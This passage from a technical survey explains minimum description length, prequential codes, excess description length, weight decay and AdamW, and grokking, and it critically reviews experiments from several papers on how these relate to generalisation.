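A non-vacuous bound limits the average loss of one particular model, usually a compressed, rounded or noisy version of the one people use. It doesn't show that the model has found the true rule, and the average loss can be low even if the model often fails on a small class of inputs. Finzi and colleagues point out that their guarantee for language models covers only single tokens in the contexts of the training text, and that how it relates to whole sequences, or to the quality of what a model writes, needs more study.

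The probability 1 − δ describes the procedure before anyone draws the data. Out of many training sets, at most a fraction δ would produce a model that violates its bound. If δ is 0.05, it doesn't follow that a particular trained model has a 95% chance of satisfying its bound. Sterkenburg stresses that applying the guarantee to a particular model takes a further step of reasoning.

No bound of this kind covers data from another source, because the first step of the proof relies on a bad rule making a mistake on a training example. A rule that is wrong only on inputs the training distribution never produces makes no such mistake, and its error on that distribution is zero. In the earlier example of training on short sums, suppose the numbers have up to three digits. One rule adds correctly, and another adds only the last three digits of each number. Both fit perfectly, however many examples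 there are, and the rule with the shorter description gets the better guarantee. On longer numbers, the second rule is almost always wrong.

Bounding a model's error in deployment requires knowing how deployment differs from training. If the error on the training distribution is at most 7%, and 70% of the inputs in deployment come from that distribution while 30% are of some new kind, the model could still be wrong about every new input. The bound therefore implies only that the error in deployment is at most 0.7 × 7% + 30%, or about 35%. More training data from the old source can lower the 7% but not the 30%.

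Yang, Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the choice of a description language. Moving to a broader language may loosen the guarantee for the training distribution by only a constant factor, but it may also change which rule is the shortest that fits. The two rules can have nearly equal guarantees and still give different outputs on inputs from outside that distribution, including cases where the shorter one fails.

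## Description length as a criterion for choosing models

An Occam bound limits the error of a model that has already been chosen, but it helps less with choosing between a short rule that makes some mistakes and a longer rule that makes fewer. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, settles such cases by measuring both the rule's length and its mistakes in bits. Under MDL, the best model is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to describe the data with the model's help.

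### Why a probability is a code length

A sender who has to report one of four outcomes, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, can use the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, and the average message takes 1.75 bits, compared with 2 for codewords of equal length. Each outcome with probability p has a codeword of log₂(1/p) bits. This choice of lengths also works for other probabilities, because Kraft's inequality holds in reverse. If the sum of 2^(−length) over all outcomes is at most 1, a code with those lengths exists. Lengths of log₂(1/p) give a sum of exactly 1, because the probabilities add up to 1. These lengths often aren't whole numbers, but a sender who encodes a long sequence as a single message loses at most one bit to rounding.

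Any model that outputs probabilities can therefore serve as a code. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90%, that label takes 0.15 bits to send. If it gives the correct label only 10%, the label takes 3.3 bits. Over a whole dataset the total is −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ), which is the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers and language models. Ordinary training thus compresses the labels, but only for a receiver who already has the trained model, so MDL also counts the bits needed to send the model.

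### The two-part code

The usual way to explain this cost involves two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob. In a two-part code she first sends a model h, in a code they have agreed on, and then sends the labels in the code that h defines:

total length = L(h) − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, h).

Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no labels, 900 of them "yes", and Alice has three candidate models.

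| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "yes" (wrong 10% of the time) | 5 | 469 | 474 |
| A rule that is wrong 2% of the time | 200 | 141 | 341 |
| A lookup table of all the labels | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

To describe the constant guess, Alice can use one bit for the answer and four bits to pick an error rate from a list of sixteen. Each of the 900 correct guesses then costs 0.15 bits and each of the 100 mistakes costs 3.3, which makes 469. With the rule, the 980 correct guesses cost 0.03 bits each and the 20 mistakes cost 5.6 each. The rule takes 195 more bits to describe than the constant guess and saves 328 on the labels, so it wins by 133 bits. The lookup table would save the remaining 141 bits at a price of 800. It's no better than sending the labels with no model at all. (With fewer labels the constant guess could have won, which matters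 for shortcuts, discussed later.)

Both terms are in bits, so λ is 1 and there is no penalty strength to tune. The choice of code instead determines how heavily complexity is penalised. A different code might describe the same rule in 400 bits, and the constant guess would then have the shorter total description. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls this version of MDL "crude" because it doesn't prescribe how to encode the model.

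The problem is especially severe for neural networks. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, as its running example. Sending the 50,000 training labels with no model takes 166,000 bits. Sending a network with a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, not counting the labels. Methods that prune and round the weights for use on mobile phones did better, but the best result the paper cites still needed over 14 million bits. Taken at face value, these figures mean that deep learning fails the MDL test badly.

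### Bits-back coding

One way to shorten the description is to send the weights imprecisely. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp worked this out in 1993, using the bits-back argument from the discussion of PAC-Bayes above. If α is the prior over the weights and β is the distribution from which Alice draws the weights she sends, the total length is

KL(β‖α) + the average bits for the labels, over weights drawn from β.

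Training can minimise this quantity directly. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) points out that it is the negative of the evidence lower bound, the standard objective in variational inference, so any variational method also yields a code length.

Blier and Ollivier expected the variational code to compress well and were surprised when it did not. On CIFAR-10 the best variational code took 89,000 bits, about half the length of the plain list. It came from a small network whose accuracy on new images was 66.5% according to the paper's table and 61.6% according to its text, while ordinary training reached over 90%. Choosing a network by this code length would therefore have given a poor classifier. The method did handle random labels sensibly. On MNIST digits with random labels, the code length settled at that of the plain list and the weights contained no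 information, even though the same network could memorise the labels under ordinary training.

### The prequential code

The prequential code (the name combines "predictive" and "sequential") avoids sending weights altogether. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the network's architecture, its starting weights, the optimiser and all its settings, including the random seed. Alice sends the first block of labels with no model, at log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits each if there are ten classes. Both of them now have those labels, so both train the network on them and get identical weights. Alice encodes the second block with the probabilities that this partly trained network outputs. Bob has the same network, so he can decode them. They both train on the two blocks, Alice encodes the third with the result, and so on to the end. The total length is

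L_preq = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, model trained on the earlier examples).

After the last block Bob trains once more and has the same final network as Alice, although she sent him only labels.

A prequential version of the constant guess from the example above predicts "yes" with probability (number of "yes" so far + 1) / (number of labels so far + 2). The first label then takes one bit. If it is "yes", a second "yes" has probability 2/3 and takes 0.58 bits, and a third takes 0.42. For 900 "yes" and 100 "no", in any order, the total is 474.4 bits. If Alice and Bob had known the 90% figure from the start, the labels would have taken 469.0 bits. The extra 5.4 bits come from learning the figure from the data, and are close to the 5 bits that the two-part code used to state it.

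This difference is the regret:

regret = L_preq − (bits for the same labels under the final model).

On a plot of the loss on each new example against the number of examples seen, the area between the learning curve and the final loss measures how much the model learned from the labels, in bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses this area as an estimate of the final model's description length. A model that needs few examples to reach its final loss has a small area and so a short description. Normalised maximum likelihood is a code with better theoretical properties, but it requires fitting the model to every dataset that could have occurred, which is infeasible for a neural network.

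With the prequential code, Blier and Ollivier compressed the CIFAR-10 labels to 45,300 bits, or 27% of the plain list, using a network with 93.3% accuracy on new images. On MNIST they needed 4,100 bits instead of 199,000. So deep networks do meet the MDL criterion, and the earlier failure came from poor codes for the weights. However, these totals don't include any bits for what Alice and Bob agree on beforehand. If they try 50 training set-ups and keep the best, they should add only 5.6 bits to identify it. It's harder to say how many bits to add for the years researchers had spent refining their network designs on these same images.

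The prequential code is also an imperfect measure of complexity because it depends on the training procedure as well as the final function. A network that learns slowly gets a long code even if it ends up with a simple rule. Calculating the code exactly also takes a lot of computation, since it would mean retraining the network after every example. In practice people divide the data into a few dozen blocks and retrain only after each block.

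### Does the regret predict the generalisation gap?

If regret measures the complexity of what a network has learned, it should be larger for networks that generalise worse. Yang and colleagues test this in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* and also try to prove that regret is a description length. There is reason to doubt this, since a prequential code encodes only labels, not weights.

Their theorem concerns a hypothetical series of training runs on the same inputs, with the source generating new labels for each run. The final weights would then follow some distribution T. When training is deterministic, the expected regret is at least the average of log₂(1/T(weights)), the length of the final weights in a code tailored to that training procedure. When training involves random choices, the bits-back argument applies, and the relevant length is shorter by the number of bits Bob recovers.

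The theorem requires the trained network to give the actual training labels at least as much probability as someone could infer from the weights alone:

p(labels | inputs, final model) ≥ T(labels | inputs, final weights).

A network that underfits violates this condition because the left side is too small, and a network whose weights nearly determine the training labels violates it because the right side is close to one. Yang and colleagues regard the condition as typical of networks that nearly fit their data, arguing that many different sets of labels lead to the same weights. That claim seems doubtful for a network with millions of floating-point weights, because changing a single label would normally change at least one weight slightly. They acknowledge that nobody can check the condition directly and rely on experiments instead.

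They also derive a generalisation bound from the theorem, for a test set fixed in advance, but it is very loose. The bound multiplies the expected regret by 2/δ, which is 40 when δ is 0.05. Blier and Ollivier's figure of 45,300 bits for CIFAR-10 roughly indicates the regret of a good network with almost no training loss. Forty times that is 36 bits per label, whereas listing the labels without compression takes 3.3 bits each.

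For CIFAR-10 they trained 540 ResNets on subsets of 15,000 images, varying the depth, weight decay, batch size, random seed and choice of images. Across the runs with training accuracy above 85%, the correlation between regret and the generalisation gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification errors. The next best measure, a mutual-information measure that combines the weights with the network's internal activations, had correlations of 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for errors. For an estimate of the information in the weights alone, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.08. For CIFAR-100 they trained 99 networks on all 50,000 images and again report a strong correlation. Three of those runs had negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on a description length. These networks were badly underfitted, with very strong weight decay and training accuracy below 25%, so the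 theorem didn't apply to them.

A correlation of 0.92 is less surprising than it looks. When the final network fits its training data almost perfectly, encoding the labels with it takes close to zero bits, so the regret is nearly the whole prequential length, which is the sum of losses on blocks the network had not yet trained on. The block sizes in these experiments grow geometrically, and the last block holds roughly an eighth of the data. In effect, the regret averages a series of held-out tests, most of them on weaker versions of the same network. It needs no separate test set, but it is closer to a measurement of generalisation than to an explanation of it. An equally strong correlation would be much more impressive for a complexity measure computed only from the final weights.

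### Excess description length

Regret measures all the information the model learned from the labels, including noise. If Alice's 1,000 labels came from coin tosses and her network eventually memorised them, the prequential length would be about 1,000 bits, while encoding the labels with the final model would take none. The regret would therefore be about 1,000 bits of useless information.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, change what one subtracts. Their excess description length (EDL) is

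EDL = L_preq − n × (the final model's average loss on new examples).

For coin-toss labels, each new label also takes about one bit to encode, so the EDL is about 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. Zero is the intended result, because the network learned nothing about the source, however much it trained. In general, the EDL measures how many bits from the training labels help to predict new ones.

Donoway and colleagues prove that the EDL is non-negative on average, provided that no training step is expected to increase the loss on new data. Networks that memorise random labels often break this condition. Like those in the double-descent experiment described earlier, they end up with a much higher loss on new data than they would get by giving every label equal probability. This would make the EDL strongly negative, which Donoway and colleagues say indicates that training has damaged generalisation. The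 value of zero for random labels therefore applies when training stops early enough or when the network keeps its predictions even.

The measure is meant to show whether fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a specific task) elicits an ability that the model already had but didn't display, or teaches one that it lacked. Accuracy before fine-tuning can be equally low in both cases. The difference matters for safety because someone with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a hidden ability, whereas teaching a new one takes more information.

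Donoway and colleagues argue from toy models that EDL per example should change differently with dataset size when training elicits an ability than when it teaches one. Examples that elicit an ability only have to indicate which of several known skills to use. The first few provide most of this information, so the EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. Examples that teach an ability with many components must cover all of them. If there are 100 components and each example shows one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to see them all. Until then, each further example can make the earlier ones more useful, so the EDL per example may rise before it falls. Learning the format of the answers can hide this pattern, since a model picks up a phrase like "The answer is" very quickly. They therefore recommend counting bits only for the answer itself.

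One of the paper's toy models concerns how much information a single label can provide. If 1,024 rules are equally probable and only one of them predicts "yes" for some input, then a "yes" provides ten bits of information and leaves a single rule. A surprising yes/no label can therefore carry far more than one bit. The paper also claims that the average information from a label can exceed the label's own entropy, which is wrong because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. In this example, the label would usually be "no", which would rule out only one of the 1,024 rules. A few examples can therefore elicit an ability only if there are few candidates to begin with, or if someone has chosen the examples well.

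The evidence so far consists of these toy models and a preview of experiments that Donoway and colleagues attribute to a companion paper. In the preview, eliciting began to strain small fine-tuning modules (sets of added weights) at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter, while teaching did so at more than one bit. Teaching a model a related skill beforehand turned a teaching task into an eliciting one and cut the information required by a factor of 10 to 100. If these results hold up, EDL would be a practical test for hidden abilities, but the preview gives too little detail to judge them.

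### Description length as a training objective

Besides using description length to compare trained models, one can train a network to minimise it, in place of the usual L1 or L2 penalty. Abudy and colleagues did this for six small formal languages, including strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, correctly matched brackets, nested sums, and a fragment of English that includes "dogs think that dogs sleep". The task was to give the correct probabilities for the next symbol.

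For each language, they had a small recurrent network that solved the task perfectly by reading a string one symbol at a time. They built some of these networks by hand and took others from earlier searches. They then put the perfect network into a population of random ones and ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to networks and keeps those that score better. The score was the loss on the training strings plus one of the penalties. For MDL, the penalty was the number of bits needed to list the network's units, their types, their connections and their weights. With a good objective, the search should keep the perfect network or find one equally good. The table shows the percentage by which the final network's loss on test strings exceeded the best possible loss.

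| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

MDL did best on every language. The −0.4 is possible because the test set is finite. The networks found without MDL fitted the training strings better than the perfect network did, so they had overfitted. When the search could change only the weights and not the architecture, MDL still did best on the harder languages, but the methods hardly differed on the two simplest.

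Even MDL didn't always keep the perfect solution. For strings with two kinds of bracket, the perfect network took 579 bits to encode and the training strings took another 2,122. The search replaced it with a network that took 327 bits, with 2,130 for the strings. This saved 243 bits in total but made predictions on test strings 2% worse. In toy English, the chosen network at first gave zero probability to a symbol that did occur, which made the loss infinite, so the researchers capped it. These choices were correct by the MDL criterion because, with the data available, encoding the details that the shorter networks got wrong would have taken more bits than it saved.

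The comparison has other limits. Every search started with a correct network in the population, so the results show which objective preserves a good solution, not which one helps find it. Abudy and colleagues used one random seed. The scores weight test strings by their true probability, so they mostly reflect short, common strings and give little evidence about generalisation to long ones. In a separate test, they started gradient descent from the perfect weights and found that it moved away from them with L1, L2 or no penalty. They tried only one penalty strength in that test, λ = 1, which practitioners would normally tune, and they had to leave out MDL because gradient descent can't minimise it.

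### Objectives for transformers

Abudy and colleagues' code describes each weight separately, so it can miss patterns that span many weights. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, asked whether some objective could reward a network for capturing any regularity at all. Their standard of comparison is the best two-part code that uses the shortest program for the model:

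min over f of [K(f) − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, f)],

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f. They call a family of objectives asymptotically optimal if, as the network gets more layers and a longer context, the smallest achievable value comes within a constant of this standard. The constant must not depend on the data.

Shaw and colleagues prove that such objectives exist for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They construct a transformer that imitates a general-purpose computer. A sequence of extra tokens in front of the input holds a program, and the remaining weights act as the interpreter that runs it. A prior that gives each program of k bits a code length of k bits then yields such an objective. They note two limitations. Nobody would want to train that network, since imitating a simple computer step by step wastes most of what a transformer can do. The constant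 may also be large, in which case the guarantee is empty for any dataset of realistic size.

They also give a version that gradient descent can optimise, a bits-back code whose prior is a mixture of several bell curves. Groups of weights share these curves, and training adjusts the curves along with the weights. If the weights cluster around a few values, the curves can become narrow spikes at those values, and each weight then takes few bits to describe. As in any bits-back code, weights that don't matter add nothing to the description length.

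They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The training set had 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits, and the OOD test used strings of 21 to 40 digits. They wrote a short algorithm (go through the string and flip a bit at each 1) and compiled it into the weights of a 42-layer transformer. That network took about 870 bits under their objective, fitted the training data perfectly and classified every longer string correctly. Networks trained from random weights also fitted the training data, but they classified only 60.4% of the longer strings correctly with the new objective and 56.4% without it, where guessing would get about 50%.

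Training on the new objective from random weights produced a network with a code length of 2.8 million bits, whereas a plain list of the 100,000 answers would have taken 100,000 bits. The good solution scored better on the objective than this network by a factor of more than 3,000, but the optimiser never got near it. This is encouraging for description length as a criterion for choosing models, though it suggests that training on it directly may not work well.

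### Why gradient descent has trouble with bits

Gradient descent depends on how the objective changes when a weight moves slightly, and an exact count of bits doesn't provide this. In Abudy and colleagues' encoding, the weight 1/10 has a short code, 11/100 has a longer one and 1/8 has a short one again. Between any two simple fractions there are countless complicated ones, so the length jumps up and down and has no slope to follow. Units and connections also can't be removed gradually. Abudy and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which only has to compare scores. Each of their searches ran on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, for networks small enough to draw on a page, and a similar search isn't feasible for a language model.

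Adding noise to the weights, as in bits-back coding, makes the objective smooth, but good solutions can still be hard to reach. Shaw and colleagues studied a tiny network that only had to copy four binary digits from input to output. Their hand-written solution had a total length of 99 bits, while the best result from training that started with random weights was 337 bits. When the description-length penalty was at full strength, training removed nearly all the information from the weights and accuracy fell to 54%. The bell curves that made up the prior formed several narrow spikes in the hand-written solution but merged into one broad hump in the trained network.

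A plausible reason is that the weights and the prior depend on each other. Narrow spikes in the prior save bits only once the weights have clustered, and there is little pressure on the weights to cluster until the prior has spikes. Random starting weights are spread out, so a broad prior gives the shortest code at the start of training, and the prior stays broad. Shaw and colleagues suggest optimisation methods that discourage this collapse, or a different family of codes. Switching from Adam, their usual optimiser, to plain stochastic gradient descent lowered accuracy on long strings in the parity experiment to 49.6%.

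Fixing the prior as a single bell curve centred on zero removes the difficulty. The description length of a weight is then a constant plus a term proportional to the weight's square, so the penalty has a slope everywhere and pulls every weight smoothly towards zero. This is the L2 penalty, and weight decay relies on the same prior. According to Shaw and colleagues' analysis, this prior gives a poor code. Storing one bit of a program in a weight takes more than one bit, and unless someone also adjusts the network's size to the task, the total description length grows with the number of weights, whether or not the function needs them.

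## Weight decay: what the penalty does and when it helps

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. It is standard in training large networks, even though the Gaussian prior behind it gives a poor code for the weights. Its benefit in linear regression can be explained exactly. In deep networks, it partly penalises complexity and partly adjusts the optimiser. The evidence that it improves generalisation is strongest for models that train on the same data many times.

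### Shrinkage in linear regression

Suppose a model predicts y from a single feature x as w · x. With an L2 penalty, a method also known as ridge regression, training chooses the w that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (d² + λ), where d² = Σ xᵢ². Without the penalty, the answer would be w₀ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / d². The penalised weight is therefore

w = w₀ × d² / (d² + λ).

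With several features, one can rotate the axes until the features are uncorrelated in the training data. Rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared weights, so the problem splits into separate one-feature problems, one for each direction. d² measures how strongly the training inputs vary along a direction. With λ = 10, a strong direction with d² = 100 keeps 91% of its weight (100/110), while a weak one with d² = 1 keeps 9% (1/11).

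Shrinking the estimated weights in the weak directions is useful because noise affects them most. If the noise in y has a variance of 10 and the true weight is 1 in both directions, the expected squared error of the estimated weight without a penalty is 10/d², which is 0.1 for the strong direction and 10 for the weak one. With λ = 10, these errors fall to 0.09 and 0.91. But if the true weight in the weak direction is 10, the penalty shrinks the estimate to about 0.9 on average, and the expected squared error rises from 10 to about 83. The penalty therefore helps when the weak directions contain mostly noise, but does harm when they contain much of the signal.

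In Bayesian terms, the penalty corresponds to a Gaussian (bell-curve) prior on the weights, which makes this assumption explicit. If the prior has variance τ² and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the most probable weights minimise Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ)²/(2σ²) + Σ wⱼ²/(2τ²). Multiplying by 2σ² gives the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². Choosing λ = 10 therefore assumes that the noise variance is ten times the prior variance of the weights, and no single value of λ is right for every data source.

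The penalty also matters less with more data. A hundred times as many examples would raise d² in the weak direction from 1 to about 100, so that direction would keep 91% of its weight instead of 9%.

### From the L2 penalty to AdamW

Gradient descent makes the link between the penalty and decay visible. If the objective is the loss plus (λ/2) Σ w², a step with learning rate η is

w ← w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg,

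where g is the gradient of the loss alone. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, so for plain gradient descent the L2 penalty and weight decay are the same thing. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, works through the smallest case. If the loss is (a/2)(w − c)², decay makes the weight settle at ac/(a + λ) and not at the minimum c. This is the ridge formula again, with the curvature a in place of d².

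The two come apart for Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient, m̂, by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient, v̂. If the penalty's gradient λw goes into these averages, Adam divides it too, and weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter introduced, applies the decay separately. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, write the update in two parts:

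θ′ = θₜ − γ m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

θₜ₊₁ = θ′ − γλθₜ

Here θ is the weights, γ is the learning rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every weight now shrinks by the same fraction, γλ. This "decoupled" decay is no longer equivalent to adding an L2 penalty to the loss, so the same value of λ has different effects in the two methods.

Writing uₜ for Adam's ratio m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε), the update becomes

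θₜ₊₁ = (1 − γλ) θₜ + γλ × (−uₜ/λ).

The current weights are an exponential moving average of past updates, in which older updates count for less. Han and colleagues credit this interpretation to Wang and Aitchison. The averaging time is 1/(γλ) steps, after which an update's contribution has fallen to 37% of its initial value. With a learning rate γ of 0.001 and a decay λ of 0.1, the averaging time is 10,000 steps. Raising the decay to 1.0 shortens it to 1,000.

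The starting weights and anything learned early therefore fade unless later gradients reinforce them. The formula also shows that a decay value tells you little without the learning rate, since at the same λ, a run with ten times the learning rate has a tenth of the averaging time.

### Small weights and normalisation layers

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. If a weight matrix feeds directly into such a layer, multiplying the matrix by ten leaves the network's output unchanged. Weight decay can therefore shrink the matrix throughout training without making the function any simpler. The earlier rescaling problem involved two layers whose changes cancelled out, but here rescaling a single layer is enough.

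What decay changes in this case is the effective step size. An update of fixed size turns a short weight vector further than a long one. Because the loss doesn't depend on the vector's length, the gradient is at right angles to the vector. Each gradient step therefore makes it longer, adding γ²|u|² to its squared length by Pythagoras' theorem, while decay removes about 2γλ|w|². The two balance when |w|² = γ|u|²/(2λ). At that length, each update has a size, relative to the weights, of

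γ|u| / |w| = √(2γλ).

With a learning rate of 0.001, this is 1.4% per step for a decay of 0.1 and 4.5% for a decay of 1.0. The result is only approximate for AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a different amount, so its updates are not exactly at right angles to the weights. In such layers, raising the decay has much the same effect as raising the learning rate.

The formula also predicts that the weights will shrink late in training, when practitioners lower the learning rate, because the balanced length is proportional to √γ. Apte reports this shrinkage for Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, and proposes multiplying the decay by the ratio of the current learning rate to its peak, which keeps the norm roughly constant. In a language model with 932 million parameters, the modified version needed 264,000 steps to reach the validation loss that standard decay reached in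 374,000. Both runs used the same settings, so it isn't clear how much of the gain a better-tuned constant decay would have produced. Still, the result fits the view that decay mainly helps the optimiser when data are plentiful.

### Lower rank

Weight decay also penalises the product of two weight matrices when a network multiplies them with nothing in between. Attention layers, which let a language model relate the words of a text to one another, do this with their "query" and "key" matrices. In the simplest case, the network depends on two weights a and b only through their product s. For a given s, the sum a² + b² is smallest when a and b have equal size, and it then equals 2|s|. Penalising the squares of the two weights therefore amounts to penalising the absolute value of their product.

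An absolute-value penalty can set a small quantity to exactly zero, whereas ridge regression only shrinks it. Suppose s = ab, the loss is (d²/2)(s − 5)² and the penalty is (λ/2)(a² + b²), with λ = 10. The best s is 5 − λ/d², or zero if that is negative. This gives 4.9 for a strong direction with d² = 100 and zero for a weak one with d² = 1.

The same argument applies to the singular values of a whole matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million entries, but if its rank is 10, about 20,000 numbers are enough to store it. A low-rank matrix is therefore simple in the description-length sense, and rescaling it doesn't change its rank.

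Han and colleagues cite earlier evidence that weight decay lowers the rank of attention layers, and report that it also regularised the attention matrices in their own models. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, links how singular values behave during training to memorisation, regularisation and grokking. It is hard to tell from such evidence whether lower rank itself improves predictions, because decay also changes the effective step size.

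### Grokking: two solutions that fit equally well

A preference between solutions is easiest to see when two very different ones fit the training data perfectly, as in modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and training uses only some of them. The network can memorise the answers to the training pairs or learn a rule that works for every pair.

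In 2021, Power and colleagues reported that networks on small tasks of this kind first memorised the training data and then, after much more training, began to answer the remaining cases correctly. They called this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues later worked out how such a network does modular addition. It represents each number as angles on several circles and adds the angles, which wrap around after a full turn just as the sums wrap around at 113.

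Ridge regression shows how such a delay can arise. When there are more features than examples, the training inputs don't vary along some directions, so d² is zero there. The starting weights in these directions have no effect on the training error but affect predictions on new inputs. Only decay changes them, by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay. If both are 0.01, shrinking these weights takes on the order of 10,000 steps, while the weights in a direction with a curvature of 1 fit the data within a few hundred. Test error therefore keeps falling long after training error has levelled off. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solves this case for training with momentum, which carries a fraction β of each step over into the next. The time scale is then (1 − β)/(ηλ) when the decay is weak. In Kim's experiments, the delay in modular addition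 followed the same scaling.

### Circuit efficiency

A linear model has no competing rules, so we can't use it to explain why a network's second solution is better than its first. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation based on circuits, the internal mechanisms that turn inputs into answers. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits (a classifier's raw scores for the possible answers) with a small weight norm.

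Once a network fits the training data, it can still lower its loss by enlarging its logits, which makes its answers more confident. This normally takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. If the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, training can lower the total loss further by strengthening the first and weakening the second. Varma and colleagues name three conditions for grokking: one circuit generalises while the other doesn't, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it is also slower to learn.

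Varma and colleagues used a simulation to check that these conditions are enough. Two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits, and training adjusted only the strength of each. With all three conditions in place, the familiar delay appeared. When they made the generalising table less efficient, test loss never fell. When both tables were equally quick to learn, test loss fell along with training loss. The simulation confirms the logic of the argument, but they don't claim that it reproduces a real network.

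On this account, whether weight decay favours the rule depends on the amount of data. A rule for modular addition doesn't have to change when someone adds another training pair, so its efficiency should stay constant. A memorising circuit has to store each new answer, which should make it less efficient. Memorising should therefore be more efficient than the rule on a very small dataset and less efficient above some critical size, so weight decay should favour the rule only above that size. The MDL example shows the same trade-off in bits, since the constant guess could have given the shortest total description if there had been fewer labels.

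Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on small transformers. To measure the efficiency of memorisation, they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. For a given logit size, these networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not. Results varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

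They also predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule from the full dataset loses it again if training continues on a subset below the critical size. Their experiments confirmed this, with test accuracy dropping sharply from high to nearly zero as the subset became smaller. The drop happened at the same subset size for every strength of decay they tried, as the theory implies, because decay strength affects how fast training moves between the circuits but not which circuit is more efficient. They found the same pattern on nine other tasks. This is the best evidence for the account, because few theories of deep learning have predicted such an odd result before anyone had seen it.

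Another prediction has weaker support. The theory allows, but does not require, a network trained near the critical dataset size to end up with a mixture of both circuits and partial test accuracy. In 200 runs on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six networks clearly did.

### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection to this account is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent also has implicit biases towards the efficient circuit, and that weight decay adds to them. This would explain why grokking without decay is slower and harder to produce, but it is a conjecture added to save the theory, and they did not test it.

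Two papers from 2026 reach different but compatible results on how essential weight decay is. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a model in which delayed generalisation occurs even without decay. In that model, regularisation changes the length of the delay, and too much of it can make the target test error unreachable. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) finds that two-layer networks trained on modular addition need a minimum amount of decay to form the circle-based structure. Both results can hold because any slow process that improves predictions on new data can produce delayed generalisation, while the circle-based rule is one particular solution that networks may need weight decay to reach.

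When decay is present, it largely controls the outcome. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compares depths, architectures and activation functions (the functions, such as ReLU, that a network's units apply), and finds that decay mattered most but worked only within a narrow range. In five networks of the same width, grokking came when the typical weight had shrunk to about 0.022. Networks with ReLU and the smoother GELU grokked at almost the same weight size, but the GELU networks reached it 6.9 times faster. This suggests that weight size predicts grokking better than the number of steps does, at least among networks of the same width.

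*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps the range in more detail. It covers 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 weight decay strengths. All the runs trained on the same 368 of the 529 possible pairs. The paper groups the runs by whether they ended above 90% accuracy on the training pairs and on the remaining pairs, and gives one example of each outcome.

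| Outcome | Learning rate | Decay | Averaging time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised only | 0.87 | 0.000033 | 34,900 |
| Grokked | 2.36 | 0.00012 | 3,600 |
| Fitted the training data, then lost the fit | 1.43 | 0.0012 | 560 |
| Never fitted the training data | 28.7 | 0.00019 | 180 |

Each run's averaging time is one divided by the product of the two settings. The grokking example first passed 90% on the held-out pairs at step 8,300, or after 2.3 averaging times. If the memorising example also needed 2.3 averaging times, it would take about 81,000 steps to pass 90%, so some networks that only memorised may not have trained for long enough.

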